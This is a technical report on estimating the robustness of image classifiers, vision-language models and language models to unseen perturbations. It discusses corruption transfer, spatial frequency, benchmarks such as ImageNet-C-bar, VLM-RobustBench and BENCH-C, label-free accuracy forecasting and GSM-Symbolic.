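A tester with access to the training data should first search it for captions that name the change and for the nearest neighbours of a sample of test images. Looking at the matches by eye helps, because a similarity score from one network may miss resemblances that are obvious to a person. The tester should also check which alterations were applied during training, such as blurring or hiding parts of the picture, since these don't appear in the stored images.

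Next, the tester measures how common the change is in the training data. The 2024 method works for any style that people can label consistently. The tester labels several thousand random training pictures, trains a classifier on them, and applies it with a strict threshold to get a rough minimum. The tester should report a count as well as a percentage, because if 0.1% of 400 million pictures are mosaics, the model has trained on 400,000 of them. The tester can also report accuracy separately for test images with and without a close match in the training data, though images without one may be harder anyway.

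If the training data contains pictures similar to those in the test, the model could have learned from them, but the tester can only measure how much it did by retraining without them. The tester should remove every training picture in the test's style, as well as the closest matches, and compare the retrained model with one trained on an equally large random sample. Testers can rarely afford to retrain a leading model this way, but smaller models can give a useful indication. Each CLIP model in the two removal experiments took several days to train on a machine with at most eight graphics processors, and the 2024 result held even with 4 million pictures.

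None of these steps is possible when a model's training data is private. The best substitute is to invent a distortion after the developer has collected the data and apply it to photographs that have never been online. The tester should also fine-tune an open model on the distortion to show that the task can be done. Even then, the developer may have trained on something similar, so the tester should report the score as accuracy under that distortion and state that they don't know whether the distortion was new to the model.

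## Predicting robustness to a perturbation before testing it

A tester can try only a limited number of perturbations, and a model in use will encounter others. It would help to predict whether a model that handles noise and blur will also handle glare on the lens, for example. One way to guess is to assume that a network that handles one distortion will handle others that look similar. This works often enough to be useful, but distortions that look alike to a person may affect a network quite differently.

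### Training on one distortion and testing on another

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues found that a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed at chance on uniform noise. They also trained two networks on eight kinds of distortion each, leaving out uniform noise for one and salt-and-pepper noise for the other. Each network reached high accuracy on all eight of its training distortions but only around 11 to 14% on the noise left out. A network trained on the left-out noise scored above 70%, and guessing would give about 6%.

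Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, got much better results from a similar experiment on the small images of CIFAR-10. For each of 13 corruptions, they trained a network on the other 12 and tested it on that one. They also trained a network on Gaussian noise alone. The table gives the percent accuracy on some of the corruptions.

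| Test corruption | Ordinary training | Training on Gaussian noise | Training on all the other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 93.4 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 90.2 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 85.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | 94.5 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 90.2 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 90.6 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 92.4 | 94.1 |

Training on the other corruptions helped a lot with shot noise, barely helped with fog and slightly hurt with brightness. When Yin and colleagues left out shot noise, the training pictures still included speckle and impulse noise, so the test pictures were not very different from what the network had trained on. In the 2018 experiment, only one other kind of noise remained in the training set.

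That can't be the whole explanation, because training on Gaussian noise alone also raised accuracy on impulse noise from 54% to 83%. Impulse noise is a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, so this is close to the transfer that failed in 2018. But the 2018 study added uniform noise only to greyscale pictures with the contrast reduced to 30%, while Yin and colleagues added fairly mild noise to ordinary colour pictures. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) also found that the training details matter. A ResNet-50 trained with properly tuned Gaussian and speckle noise easily matched the best earlier results on ImageNet-C, where most of the corruptions are not noise. So one failed attempt at transfer doesn't show that a better-tuned version would fail too.

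In the table, noise training also lowered accuracy by 25 points under reduced contrast and by 18 under fog. A tester who tested only on noise would have missed both losses.

### Spatial frequency

Yin and colleagues explain this trade-off by spatial frequency. Any picture is a sum of patterns of evenly spaced light and dark stripes. A pattern's spatial frequency is the number of stripes in a given distance. Low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high frequencies carry fine detail, such as fur and sharp edges. The Fourier transform calculates how much of each pattern a picture contains. Photographs contain mostly low frequencies.

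The same calculation works on the change that a corruption makes. If *X* is a picture, *C*(*X*) is its corrupted copy and *H* is a filter that keeps only the high frequencies, the high-frequency share of the change is

$$\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2}.$$

Gaussian noise contains all frequencies equally, so its share of high frequencies is large compared with a photograph's. The changes made by many kinds of blur also have a large share of high frequencies, because blur removes fine detail. Fog and reduced contrast mostly change the low frequencies.

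According to this account, a network trained on noisy pictures relies less on fine detail and more on low frequencies. This makes it more robust to noise but less robust to fog and low contrast, which disturb low frequencies. To test this, Yin and colleagues added one wave pattern at a time to the test pictures, always at the same strength. An ordinary network was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Networks trained on noise or on adversarial perturbations were far more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the lowest. When the added noise contained only the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as either of the others.

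They also put a filter in front of a network to remove high frequencies from every picture. Although this network was trained without noise, it also did better on noise and blur and worse on fog and contrast. That is good evidence that dependence on low frequencies causes the trade-off. The trade-off also appears on larger pictures. Noise training raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise from 45% to 70%, but lowered it from 57% to 47% under fog and from 44% to 36% under reduced contrast.

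The account predicted a new case less well. If fog does its damage at low frequencies, training on low-frequency noise should improve robustness to fog. Yin and colleagues created "fog noise", random noise with the same average amount of each frequency as fog, and trained a network on it. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on fog fell at every severity level, from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the most severe.

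They suggest that low frequencies are harder to ignore because they carry so much of a photograph's content. Another possible reason is that a pattern with the same amount of every frequency as fog can still look very different from fog, because its appearance also depends on where the waves line up.

Models also differ in which frequencies affect them. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) measured this in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* by taking the Fourier transform of a model's input gradient, which shows how strongly a small change to each pixel would affect the result. The frequencies a model was sensitive to depended on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. A tester who wants to use frequency to predict a model's weakness therefore has to measure that model's sensitivity.

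Yin and colleagues advise training on more varied alterations. They tested AutoAugment, a mixture of image changes that a search program had chosen to maximise clean accuracy. They first removed its brightness and contrast changes, which are also in the CIFAR-10-C benchmark. Training with the remaining changes raised average accuracy on the benchmark from 77% to 86% and improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation, but it made the network less robust at some frequencies.

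### Measuring how close a training alteration is to a corruption

A broad mixture of training alterations might help because it is more likely to contain something close to the test. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) introduces a way to measure that closeness. It starts with a small experiment in which networks trained on overlaid copies of shifted, tilted or rotated pictures did much better on motion blur than an ordinary network, although none of them had trained on blur. Networks trained on colour changes did no better than the ordinary network. Several shifted copies laid over one another look much like a blurred picture, so leaving blur off the list of training alterations doesn't keep blur-like pictures out of training.

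The measure starts with a classifier that has had only standard training. Its last hidden layer turns a picture *x* into a list of features, $\hat f(x)$. To describe a transformation *t*, such as a rotation or a particular strength of fog, they apply it to a sample of pictures and average the change in the features:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\right].$$

Averaging over many pictures removes most of what is specific to any one picture and leaves the typical effect of the transformation. Two transformations are similar if their lists are close together.

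A training scheme produces many different transformations, and a corruption also varies from picture to picture. Let *A* be a large sample of transformations from the training scheme, and let $p_c$ be the distribution of the corruption. The minimal sample distance is

$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}=\min_{a\in A}\left\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)]\right\|.$$

The minimal sample distance is the distance from the corruption's average effect to the effect of the closest training alteration. Suppose there are only two features, the corruption's average effect is (3, 0), and the scheme's three alterations have effects of (3, 1), (−3, 0) and (0, 4). The distances are 1, 6 and 5, so the minimal sample distance is 1. The average of the three alterations' effects is farther away, at about 3.4.

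Mintun and colleagues measured the distance to the closest alteration instead of the average one because a few relevant examples seem to be enough. They trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. As the share of impulse noise in training fell, the distance between the averages grew steadily, but the error stayed low until impulse noise had almost disappeared. A training scheme can therefore prepare a network for many corruptions if it occasionally produces something similar to each.

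To test the measure, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 with each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible subsets of nine simple alterations, five geometric and four involving colour. They then compared each network's error on each CIFAR-10-C corruption with the distance between its training scheme and that corruption. They calculated each distance using 100 pictures, 100 samples of the corruption and 100,000 training alterations.

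For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. It was highest for impulse noise (0.90) and motion blur (0.86). Schemes closer to a corruption therefore usually produced networks with lower error on it. The pattern was much the same with features from a VGG network, so it doesn't depend on one feature extractor.

The exceptions, with weaker correlations, were pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). Mintun and colleagues suspect that their features represent brightness poorly because it is a single property that already varies a lot between pictures. For fog, the correlation across the 512 schemes was fairly good (0.68), but the distance did not predict how well AutoAugment would do.

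The measure also revealed similarities that people would probably miss. Patch Gaussian, a training method that adds Gaussian noise to square patches of a picture, came out close to frosted-glass blur. ImageNet-C classes glass blur as a blur, but the effect swaps nearby pixels at random, so the result is partly noise. This fits well with the CIFAR-10 results of Yin and colleagues, where training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy on glass blur by 24 points but lowered it on motion blur by almost four.

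The minimal sample distance lets a tester compare many training schemes without training a network on each. But it requires samples of the corruption, so it can't help with a corruption nobody has thought of. A tester who has samples can usually also apply the corruption to labelled pictures and measure a finished model's accuracy directly.

### ImageNet-C-bar, a set of dissimilar corruptions

If training methods do well on ImageNet-C because they alter training images in ways that resemble its corruptions, they should do worse on different corruptions. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar to check this. They adapted 30 new corruptions from common image filters and noise patterns, keeping the pictures recognisable to people. Then they generated 100,000 candidate sets of ten and measured how far each corruption in a set was from its nearest neighbour in ImageNet-C. The final set contains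 the ten corruptions that contributed most to this distance, including checkerboards, sparkles, concentric waves and the rippled light seen under water.

Corruptions that are farther away might simply be harder, so Mintun and colleagues chose severities that gave an ordinary ResNet-50 about the same error on both sets. They also settled on the selection method before seeing how any of the special training methods performed. The last column below, calculated from their results, shows how much of each method's improvement over ordinary training remained on the new set.

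| Training of the ResNet-50 | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C-bar (%) | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 65% |
| Stylised pictures and photographs | 52.4 | 55.8 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13% |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60% |
| Rusak and colleagues' adversarial noise | 48.8 | 53.9 | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 58% |
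| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55% |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian are nearly tied on ImageNet-C, but AugMix is four points better on the new corruptions. Patch Gaussian, which adds only one kind of distortion, loses nearly all of its advantage. The methods that kept more than half of their advantage all use a wide range of alterations. The last three rows that involve adversarial noise or DeepAugment use networks from the original papers with somewhat different training, so their percentages are less exact.

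The explanation fits the stylised pictures less well, because training on them also lost two-thirds of its benefit even though painting styles don't closely resemble any of ImageNet-C's corruptions. Mintun and colleagues say their distance measure doesn't cover such complicated methods. They suggest that stylisation mostly changes texture and so helps with high-frequency corruptions, which are less common in the new set.

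Five models, including a vision transformer and a ResNeXt trained on a very large web collection, serve as a control because their robustness doesn't come mainly from augmentation. Two did worse on the new set, by 0.1 and 1.1 points, and three did better, by 2.3 to 3.4 points. If the new corruptions were harder in general, these models should have lost accuracy too.

Training on unrelated alterations seems to do little harm as long as some relevant ones are included. AugMix normally generates about five million different alterations during training, but on CIFAR-10 Mintun and colleagues got equally good results with about 1,000 chosen at random. Using only the alterations closest to the test corruptions improved accuracy by about one point, and using only the most distant lowered it by about five.

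### What robustness to an attack predicts

Adversarial training might seem a good preparation for unknown perturbations because it uses the worst changes an attacker can find. It does help with random noise, and Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, explain why. Take a correctly classified picture and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. If a linear classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, where μ is below one half, then the nearest picture it gets wrong is at a distance of exactly

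$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit function used earlier for the accuracy line. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is about 0.23. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so a typical noisy copy is at a distance of 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. Random noise moves the picture more than 20 times as far because most of that movement runs parallel to the classifier's boundary, while an attacker can move straight towards it.

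Neural networks aren't linear, but Ford and colleagues found that several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks came close to this relationship. A tester can therefore use the error rate in noise to estimate how near the adversarial errors are. For any classifier that gets at least a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, at least half of all the noisy copies are guaranteed to lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of a picture it gets wrong. Ford and colleagues suggest using noise as a quick check on claimed defences. They tested several that other researchers had already broken, and none had improved accuracy in Gaussian noise.

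Resistance to attacks that make small pixel changes predicts resistance to noise fairly well, but not always. One network trained on handwritten digits became more robust to small attacks without becoming more robust to noise. Resistance to these attacks can also coincide with a serious weakness to other perturbations. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced accuracy under the most severe loss of contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%.

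It is also a poor guide to other attacks. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, which tests a network against six attacks it should not have trained on. One limits the total change over all pixels, and another warps the picture. The others alter its JPEG encoding, add patterned noise, or adjust simulated fog or snow until the network fails. Light snow adjusted this way can reduce accuracy more than heavy random snow, so a network that passes ImageNet-C's snow test may still fail against the snow attack.

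The score for an attack *A* compares a network's accuracy with what training against that attack can achieve, over six strengths:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

Acc is the network's accuracy under the attack at strength $\varepsilon_k$, and ATA is the best accuracy a reference network reached after adversarial training against the same attack. A score near 100 means the network does about as well as one trained against that attack. The mUAR is the mean score over the six attacks.

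Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks on various attacks, using 100 of the ImageNet classes. The table shows some of those trained on $L_\infty$ attacks, which limit how much any single pixel value can change.

| Largest pixel change in training (of 255) | Clean accuracy (%) | Score on the $L_\infty$ attack | mUAR on the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
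| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Mild adversarial training greatly improves both scores. Raising the largest allowed change from 4 to 16 then adds 17 points on the attack used in training but lowers the score on the other attacks by almost five. A developer who tracked only the $L_\infty$ score would keep raising the limit and get a network less robust to new attacks. Training on $L_2$ attacks, which limit the overall size of the change, transferred better and reached an mUAR of 50.7, though this is only about half of what networks trained on each attack achieve.

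Robustness also depends on the strength of the test attack. A network trained on $L_2$ attacks seemed to resist small warps but failed on larger ones, so success at one mild setting is weak evidence of robustness across the rest of the range.

### Forecasting accuracy without labels

Sometimes pictures from the new condition are available but unlabelled. For example, an operator may want to know how much a scratched camera lens has reduced a model's accuracy. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes average thresholded confidence, which estimates accuracy on the new condition using labelled pictures from the original conditions and unlabelled pictures from the new one.

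The method finds a confidence threshold *t* such that the share of original pictures above it equals the model's accuracy on those pictures. It then forecasts accuracy in the new conditions as the share of new pictures above the same threshold:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{original}}(\text{confidence}>t)=\text{accuracy}_{\text{original}},\qquad \text{forecast}=\mathbb{P}_{\text{new}}(\text{confidence}>t).$$

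Suppose a model is 90% accurate on the original pictures and its confidence exceeds 0.6 on 90% of them. If its confidence exceeds 0.6 on only 70% of the pictures from the scratched camera, the forecast accuracy is 70%. Garg and colleagues tested the method on synthetic corruptions, re-collected datasets and new subgroups within classes, and report forecasts two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method depends on confidence falling with accuracy. If a model becomes confidently wrong, as ResNet-50 is on ImageNet-O, the forecast will be too high.

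Agreement between models can also be used to forecast accuracy without labels for the new pictures. Two models' agreement is the share of pictures on which they give the same answer, right or wrong. A method called agreement-on-the-line fits a line to the agreement of many pairs of models on the original and new pictures, then uses that line to convert a model's accuracy on the original pictures into a forecast for the new ones. This assumes that accuracy follows the same line, so it can't work where accuracy follows no line, as with the tumour images of Camelyon17. The forecast will also mislead if the models share a shortcut, because they will then agree on the same wrong answers.

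Liu and colleagues predict robustness from how much a perturbation changes a model's embeddings. They apply the perturbation to an image at several strengths, compute the embedding of each version, and find the smallest ball that contains them all. Its radius is 0 if the perturbation leaves the embedding unchanged and 1 in the worst case. Five evenly spaced strengths were enough for a stable estimate. For both classifiers they examined, one built on CLIP and one on DINOv2, accuracy fell roughly linearly as the radius grew.

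They fitted this line on half of the pictures and predicted accuracy on the other half with small errors. This shows that the radius predicts accuracy on new pictures, but predicting accuracy under a new kind of perturbation would require a line fitted without it. Their averages give some reason for caution, because although defocus blur moved CLIP's embeddings the most, glass blur lowered its classifier's accuracy more (9.4 points compared with 8.3).

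General features of a model, such as its size and training method, were less helpful. An operator could not have used them to predict which perturbations to worry about. Larger models were usually less stable than smaller ones in the CLIP family, but the larger model was more stable in the DINOv2 family. Of a CLIP and a DINOv2 model with the same size and design, the DINOv2 model was more stable under JPEG compression (a radius of 0.038 compared with 0.084) but less stable under defocus blur (0.146 compared with 0.108).

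No method can forecast accuracy from unlabelled pictures in every case. Take the shape and texture classifiers from the beginning of the report, which agree on ordinary pictures. Suppose a method has to forecast the shape classifier's accuracy on pictures with random textures, given the classifier, labelled ordinary pictures and the new pictures without labels. The accuracy is 95% if people meant the labels to name shapes and about 6% if they meant textures. The method has the same information in both cases, so it gives the same forecast and is wrong by at least 44 points in one of them. Every label-free method therefore relies on an assumption about how labels, confidence or agreement behave after the shift, and the unlabelled pictures alone can't confirm it.

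### Why new perturbations remain hard to predict

Geirhos and colleagues point out that possible distortions are unlimited, so nobody can train on all of them. Nobody can test on all of them either. ImageNet-C's millions of pictures give a very precise estimate of the error for each corruption, but they cover only 15 types. For questions about new types, the relevant sample size is 15, or less if several of those types are nearly the same.

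On ImageNet-C-bar, AugMix lowered the average error by 5.3 points, and separate training runs differed by only about 0.2 points. But its effect on the ten individual corruptions ranged from lowering error by 25.4 points on one type of noise to raising it by 1.3 on another. The 25.4-point improvement accounted for nearly half of the total gain. If the ten were a random sample of all corruptions, the standard error of the average would be about 2.6 points, and a 95% interval would run from slightly below zero to about 11. They are not a random sample, and nobody knows how to draw one, so even this wide interval may be too optimistic.

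Combinations of perturbations make robustness harder to predict. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on Gaussian noise, and it was 57% accurate on the most severe Gaussian noise but only 10% accurate on the downloadable JPEG version of the same test, which looks almost identical to people. Averaged over all five severities, noise training raised accuracy by 27 points on the uncompressed images and by less than four on the compressed ones. The network had apparently learned to handle noise with one exact structure, which compression disturbed. Testing noise and compression separately would not have revealed this, and the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of distortions.

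Even a perfect description of the perturbation would not be enough to predict robustness, which also depends on the model. Training is underspecified, so separate runs can learn different rules from the same data. On Camelyon17, models with similar clean accuracy varied widely in their accuracy at the new hospital. A forecast based on the design, the training data and the clean accuracy would have been the same for all of them. A robustness result for one trained network therefore may not apply to a retrained version.

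It is safer to predict which of two models will be more robust than to predict their error rates. Most pairs of fairly robust models ranked the same way on ImageNet-C and LAION-C, so an existing benchmark can give a tester some guidance in choosing between two models, especially if the gap between them is large. The tester can also expect training on a similar perturbation to help, and training on a single kind of noise to help less with other perturbations. None of this reliably predicts the error rate for a perturbation outside the families already tested.

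### Holding out whole families of perturbations

The best available way to estimate robustness to a new family of perturbations is to treat a known family as if it were new. Mintun and colleagues compare the problem to ordinary machine learning, with the alterations used in training as the training set and the corruptions as the test set. Developers normally use a validation set to make choices and a separate test set for the final score. ImageNet-C's four development corruptions make a poor validation set because each resembles some of the 15 test corruptions. A network's performance on speckle noise, for instance, does little to predict its behaviour on anything but noise.

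A tester should first group the perturbations by their effect on networks. Mintun and colleagues' distances are a starting point, but a more direct check is to train a network on one perturbation and see which others it then handles better. By that measure, glass blur belongs with both the noises and the blurs, so a test that holds out noise should also remove glass blur from training. The tester should also look for ordinary augmentations that resemble a held-out perturbation, since training on overlaid, shifted copies of an image can substitute for training on motion blur.

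For each group in turn, the tester then trains a network without that group or anything close to it, and measures how much better it does on the held-out group than an ordinarily trained network. Training several networks from different random starting values shows how much the result varies by chance. The perturbation strengths should give an ordinarily trained network similar errors in every group, as in ImageNet-C-bar, so that a harder group isn't mistaken for a failure to transfer. One group should stay unused until all choices about the method are final.

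Suppose a method improves accuracy by 12 points on held-out noise, 9 on held-out blur and 2 on held-out weather, but lowers it by 3 on held-out changes of contrast. The average gain is 5 points. For someone who expects an unfamiliar type of perturbation, the range matters more than the average, because the method could easily reduce accuracy on the new type as it did on contrast. The true range is probably wider, since only four types were tested.

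This procedure works only if the tester can retrain the model. With a finished model from another company, the tester can only apply perturbations from several very different families and report each result separately. If the model will be used outdoors, testing it on a few hundred labelled pictures taken through a dirty lens, in glare and at dusk will usually be more informative than any forecast based on noise and blur results.

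## Applying perturbation tests to language and vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and some text, such as a question, and usually answers in words. Most of these models have an encoder that turns the picture into lists of numbers, a language model that does most of the reasoning and writes the answer, and a mechanism that connects the two (Vo, 2026, *From Pixels to Prompts*). A tester can blur or distort the pictures as for a classifier, but the scores are harder to interpret.

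### Answers that don't depend on the picture

If someone asks what colour the bananas in a photograph are, a model can answer "yellow" without using the photograph. Blurring it then changes nothing, and the model looks robust. To find out how much the picture matters, the tester can ask the same questions without it. *VLM-RobustBench* calls the difference the visual gain:

$$\mathrm{VG}=\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{no image}}.$$

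The vision-language model Qwen3-VL-4B scored 31.5% on one set of ten-option questions with the pictures and about 24% without them. Guessing would give 10%, so the model got much of its score from the text alone. Even a corruption that made the pictures useless should lower its score by only about seven points.

Lucky guesses can also hide failures. When a picture is damaged, some right answers become wrong and some wrong answers become right, and the fall in accuracy is the difference between the two. If a model answers 100 questions and loses ten right answers but gains eight by luck, its accuracy falls by only two points. A tester should therefore report both the number of right answers lost and the number gained.

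Developers of these models usually don't disclose their training data, so outsiders can't check how many similar pictures a model was trained on. Molmo2, one of the model families below, is an exception.

### How 133 changes affected 11 models

*VLM-RobustBench* tested 11 models with publicly available weights, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. It used 42 kinds of corruption at three strengths each, plus seven changes with no adjustable strength, such as turning the picture upside down, for a total of 133 settings. The main results cover the nine models that answered with a single letter, and not the two that write out their reasoning first.

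The questions came from two existing benchmarks. MMBench questions are mostly about what is visible in a picture, while MMMU-Pro has exam questions from 30 subjects and depends more on reasoning. The average visual gain was 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so damage to the pictures could lower accuracy much more on MMBench. The table shows the average number of accuracy points that two of the families lost on MMBench.

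| Corruption | Qwen3-VL: mild | Medium | Strong | InternVL3.5: mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 17.6 | 30.6 |
| Elastic transformation | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 | 4.7 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 13.4 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 12.4 |
| Pixelation | 0.2 | 0.4 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 13.0 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
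| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Upsampling, which enlarges the picture up to six times and fills in the new pixels by interpolation, lowered scores the most. At full strength, it reduced the nine models' scores by 26 to 34 points, while strong JPEG compression had almost no effect. The team hypothesizes that resampling and warping disturb the small patches into which the encoders divide a picture. Enlarging a picture removes nothing that a person needs to answer the question, so it would be worth checking whether the drop comes from how each model's software resizes or crops very large pictures.

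Across different corruptions, severity poorly predicted how much accuracy fell. Mild frosted-glass blur lowered MMBench accuracy by 8.1 points on average, more than most corruptions did at full strength. Frosted-glass blur also lowered accuracy more at its mildest setting than at its strongest, perhaps because a stronger blur smooths over the scrambled pixels.

Severity predicted lost accuracy better within a single type of corruption. The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.71 on MMBench and 0.34 on MMMU-Pro. In 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro, at least one higher severity lowered accuracy less than a lower one. If severity had no effect, this would happen in about 83% of cases, because only one of the six possible orders of three different accuracy drops has the drops increasing with severity.

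Many of these reversals may be due to which questions happened to be in the sample. At the mild setting, 304 of the 378 combinations of model and corruption lost one point or less on MMBench, where one point is about nine questions. The team argues that the reversals reflect true model behaviour because they fixed all the random choices in the program. Fixing those choices makes the results repeatable, but a different sample of questions could still reverse a small difference.

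The two models that write out their reasoning started with higher scores, so they could lose more points. On clean MMMU-Pro pictures, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50.0% and the ordinary version 35.2%. Under the strongest upsampling, they lost 23.1 and 8.9 points respectively, which left both at 26 to 27%. Longer reasoning therefore did not protect against that corruption, and the ordinary model did not answer more questions correctly despite its smaller drop.

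Some of the changes may also have altered the correct answer. Turning pictures upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points, inverting their colours by 10.1 and mirroring them by 6.9. The team scored all of these against the original answer key. But mirroring a picture can move a cup from the left of a plate to the right, and inverting the colours makes a red car cyan, so a model that correctly answered questions about these details in the altered picture would lose points. The figures for flips and colour changes are therefore upper limits on the harm, and a tester should remove or relabel the affected questions before concluding that models fail on these pictures.

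### BENCH-C and the distribution over answers

Accuracy also doesn't show when a model is close to changing its answer. Suppose a model gives the right option 90% probability for a clean picture and 40% for a blurred one, with no other option above 30%. It is right both times, but it may fail with slightly more blur. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025, since revised) introduces a benchmark called BENCH-C to measure such changes. It has 849 multiple-choice questions, each with 19 types of corruption at five strengths.

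Sui and colleagues chose BENCH-C's questions for their sensitivity to corruption. Three small models answered 4,000 questions from six existing benchmarks under every corruption, and the researchers kept the 1,750 on which each model changed its answer at least once as the corruption's strength varied. From these they selected questions whose answers varied most and whose content differed from those already chosen. Scores on BENCH-C therefore don't measure how often corruption causes mistakes in general. ImageNet-A scores don't either, for much the same reason, although ImageNet-A's filter selects for wrong answers rather than unstable ones.

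Let $p_k$ be the probability that a model gives to option *k*. Sui and colleagues measure how badly the model's confidence matches its correctness by

$$C=\left|\mathbf{1}\{\text{the answer is right}\}-\max_k p_k\right|.$$

This is 0 for a right answer given with complete confidence and close to 1 for a wrong answer given with near-complete confidence. They also calculate the entropy *S* of the distribution, scaled so that 0 means all the probability is on one option and 1 means the options are equally likely. If ΔC and ΔS are the changes when the picture is corrupted, the robustness alignment score is

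$$\mathrm{RAS}=-\Delta C-[\Delta C]_+[-\Delta S]_+-[\Delta S]_+[-\Delta C]_+,$$

where $[x]_+$ is *x* if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The score is negative when confidence matches correctness less well than before. It falls further if the model also becomes more decided, as when it grows surer of a wrong answer. In the example above, *C* rises from 0.1 to 0.6 and the distribution becomes flatter, so the RAS is −0.5 even though accuracy hasn't changed.

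The last term reduces the credit for an improvement if the model also becomes less certain. This is debatable, because a model that stays wrong but becomes less certain has arguably responded well to a degraded image.

Across the 13 models Sui and colleagues tested, an average of 39.9% of answers were right both before and after corruption, 12.0% went from right to wrong, 4.8% went from wrong to right, and 43.2% were wrong both times. Accuracy fell by about seven percentage points, but 23% of the originally right answers became wrong. Stronger corruption harmed the originally right answers more, while it appeared to improve some of the wrong ones. Sui and colleagues interpret those gains as instability, which makes sense because a model that guesses more will sometimes be right by chance.

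When a model's answer stayed correct, its confidence in that answer fell by only 1.9 percentage points on average. The new score ranked the 13 models in nearly the same order as accuracy loss did, with no model moving more than two places. The distributions are more useful for studying how a particular model fails. When Gemma 3 switched to a wrong answer and stayed wrong as the corruption got stronger, its distribution became more concentrated on average. An operator who relied on low confidence as a warning would have missed many of those errors.

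Commercial models often don't provide these probabilities, but a tester can estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. On 100 questions with one type of corruption, this method gave a RAS of −0.036 for Qwen3-VL-Plus, compared with −0.037 from the model's own probabilities.

### Changing names, numbers and clauses in a text problem

The same method works on text. A model may answer a well-known mathematics problem correctly from memory if the problem and its solution were in its training data. A tester who can't search the training data can change such problems slightly and compare the model's scores on the original and changed versions.

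Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, perturbed GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems. They turned 100 problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 test sets of 100 problems that require the same steps as the originals. New names had little effect on accuracy, while new numbers lowered it more. For 21 of the 25 models they tested, the score on the original problems was on the high side of the 50 scores on the new sets, which they suggest is because some of the originals had been in the training data. The drop from the original problems to the new ones was negligible for GPT-4o and larger for several small models.

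GSM-Symbolic tests language models on math word problems with added clauses that look relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model tested with such clauses, by more than 65% in the worst case.

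These results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show why the type of change matters. Changing a name or adding an irrelevant clause preserves the answer, so it is a perturbation in the sense used for images. Changing a number usually creates a new problem with a new answer, though many papers also call this a perturbation.

### Changing a problem so that the old method fails

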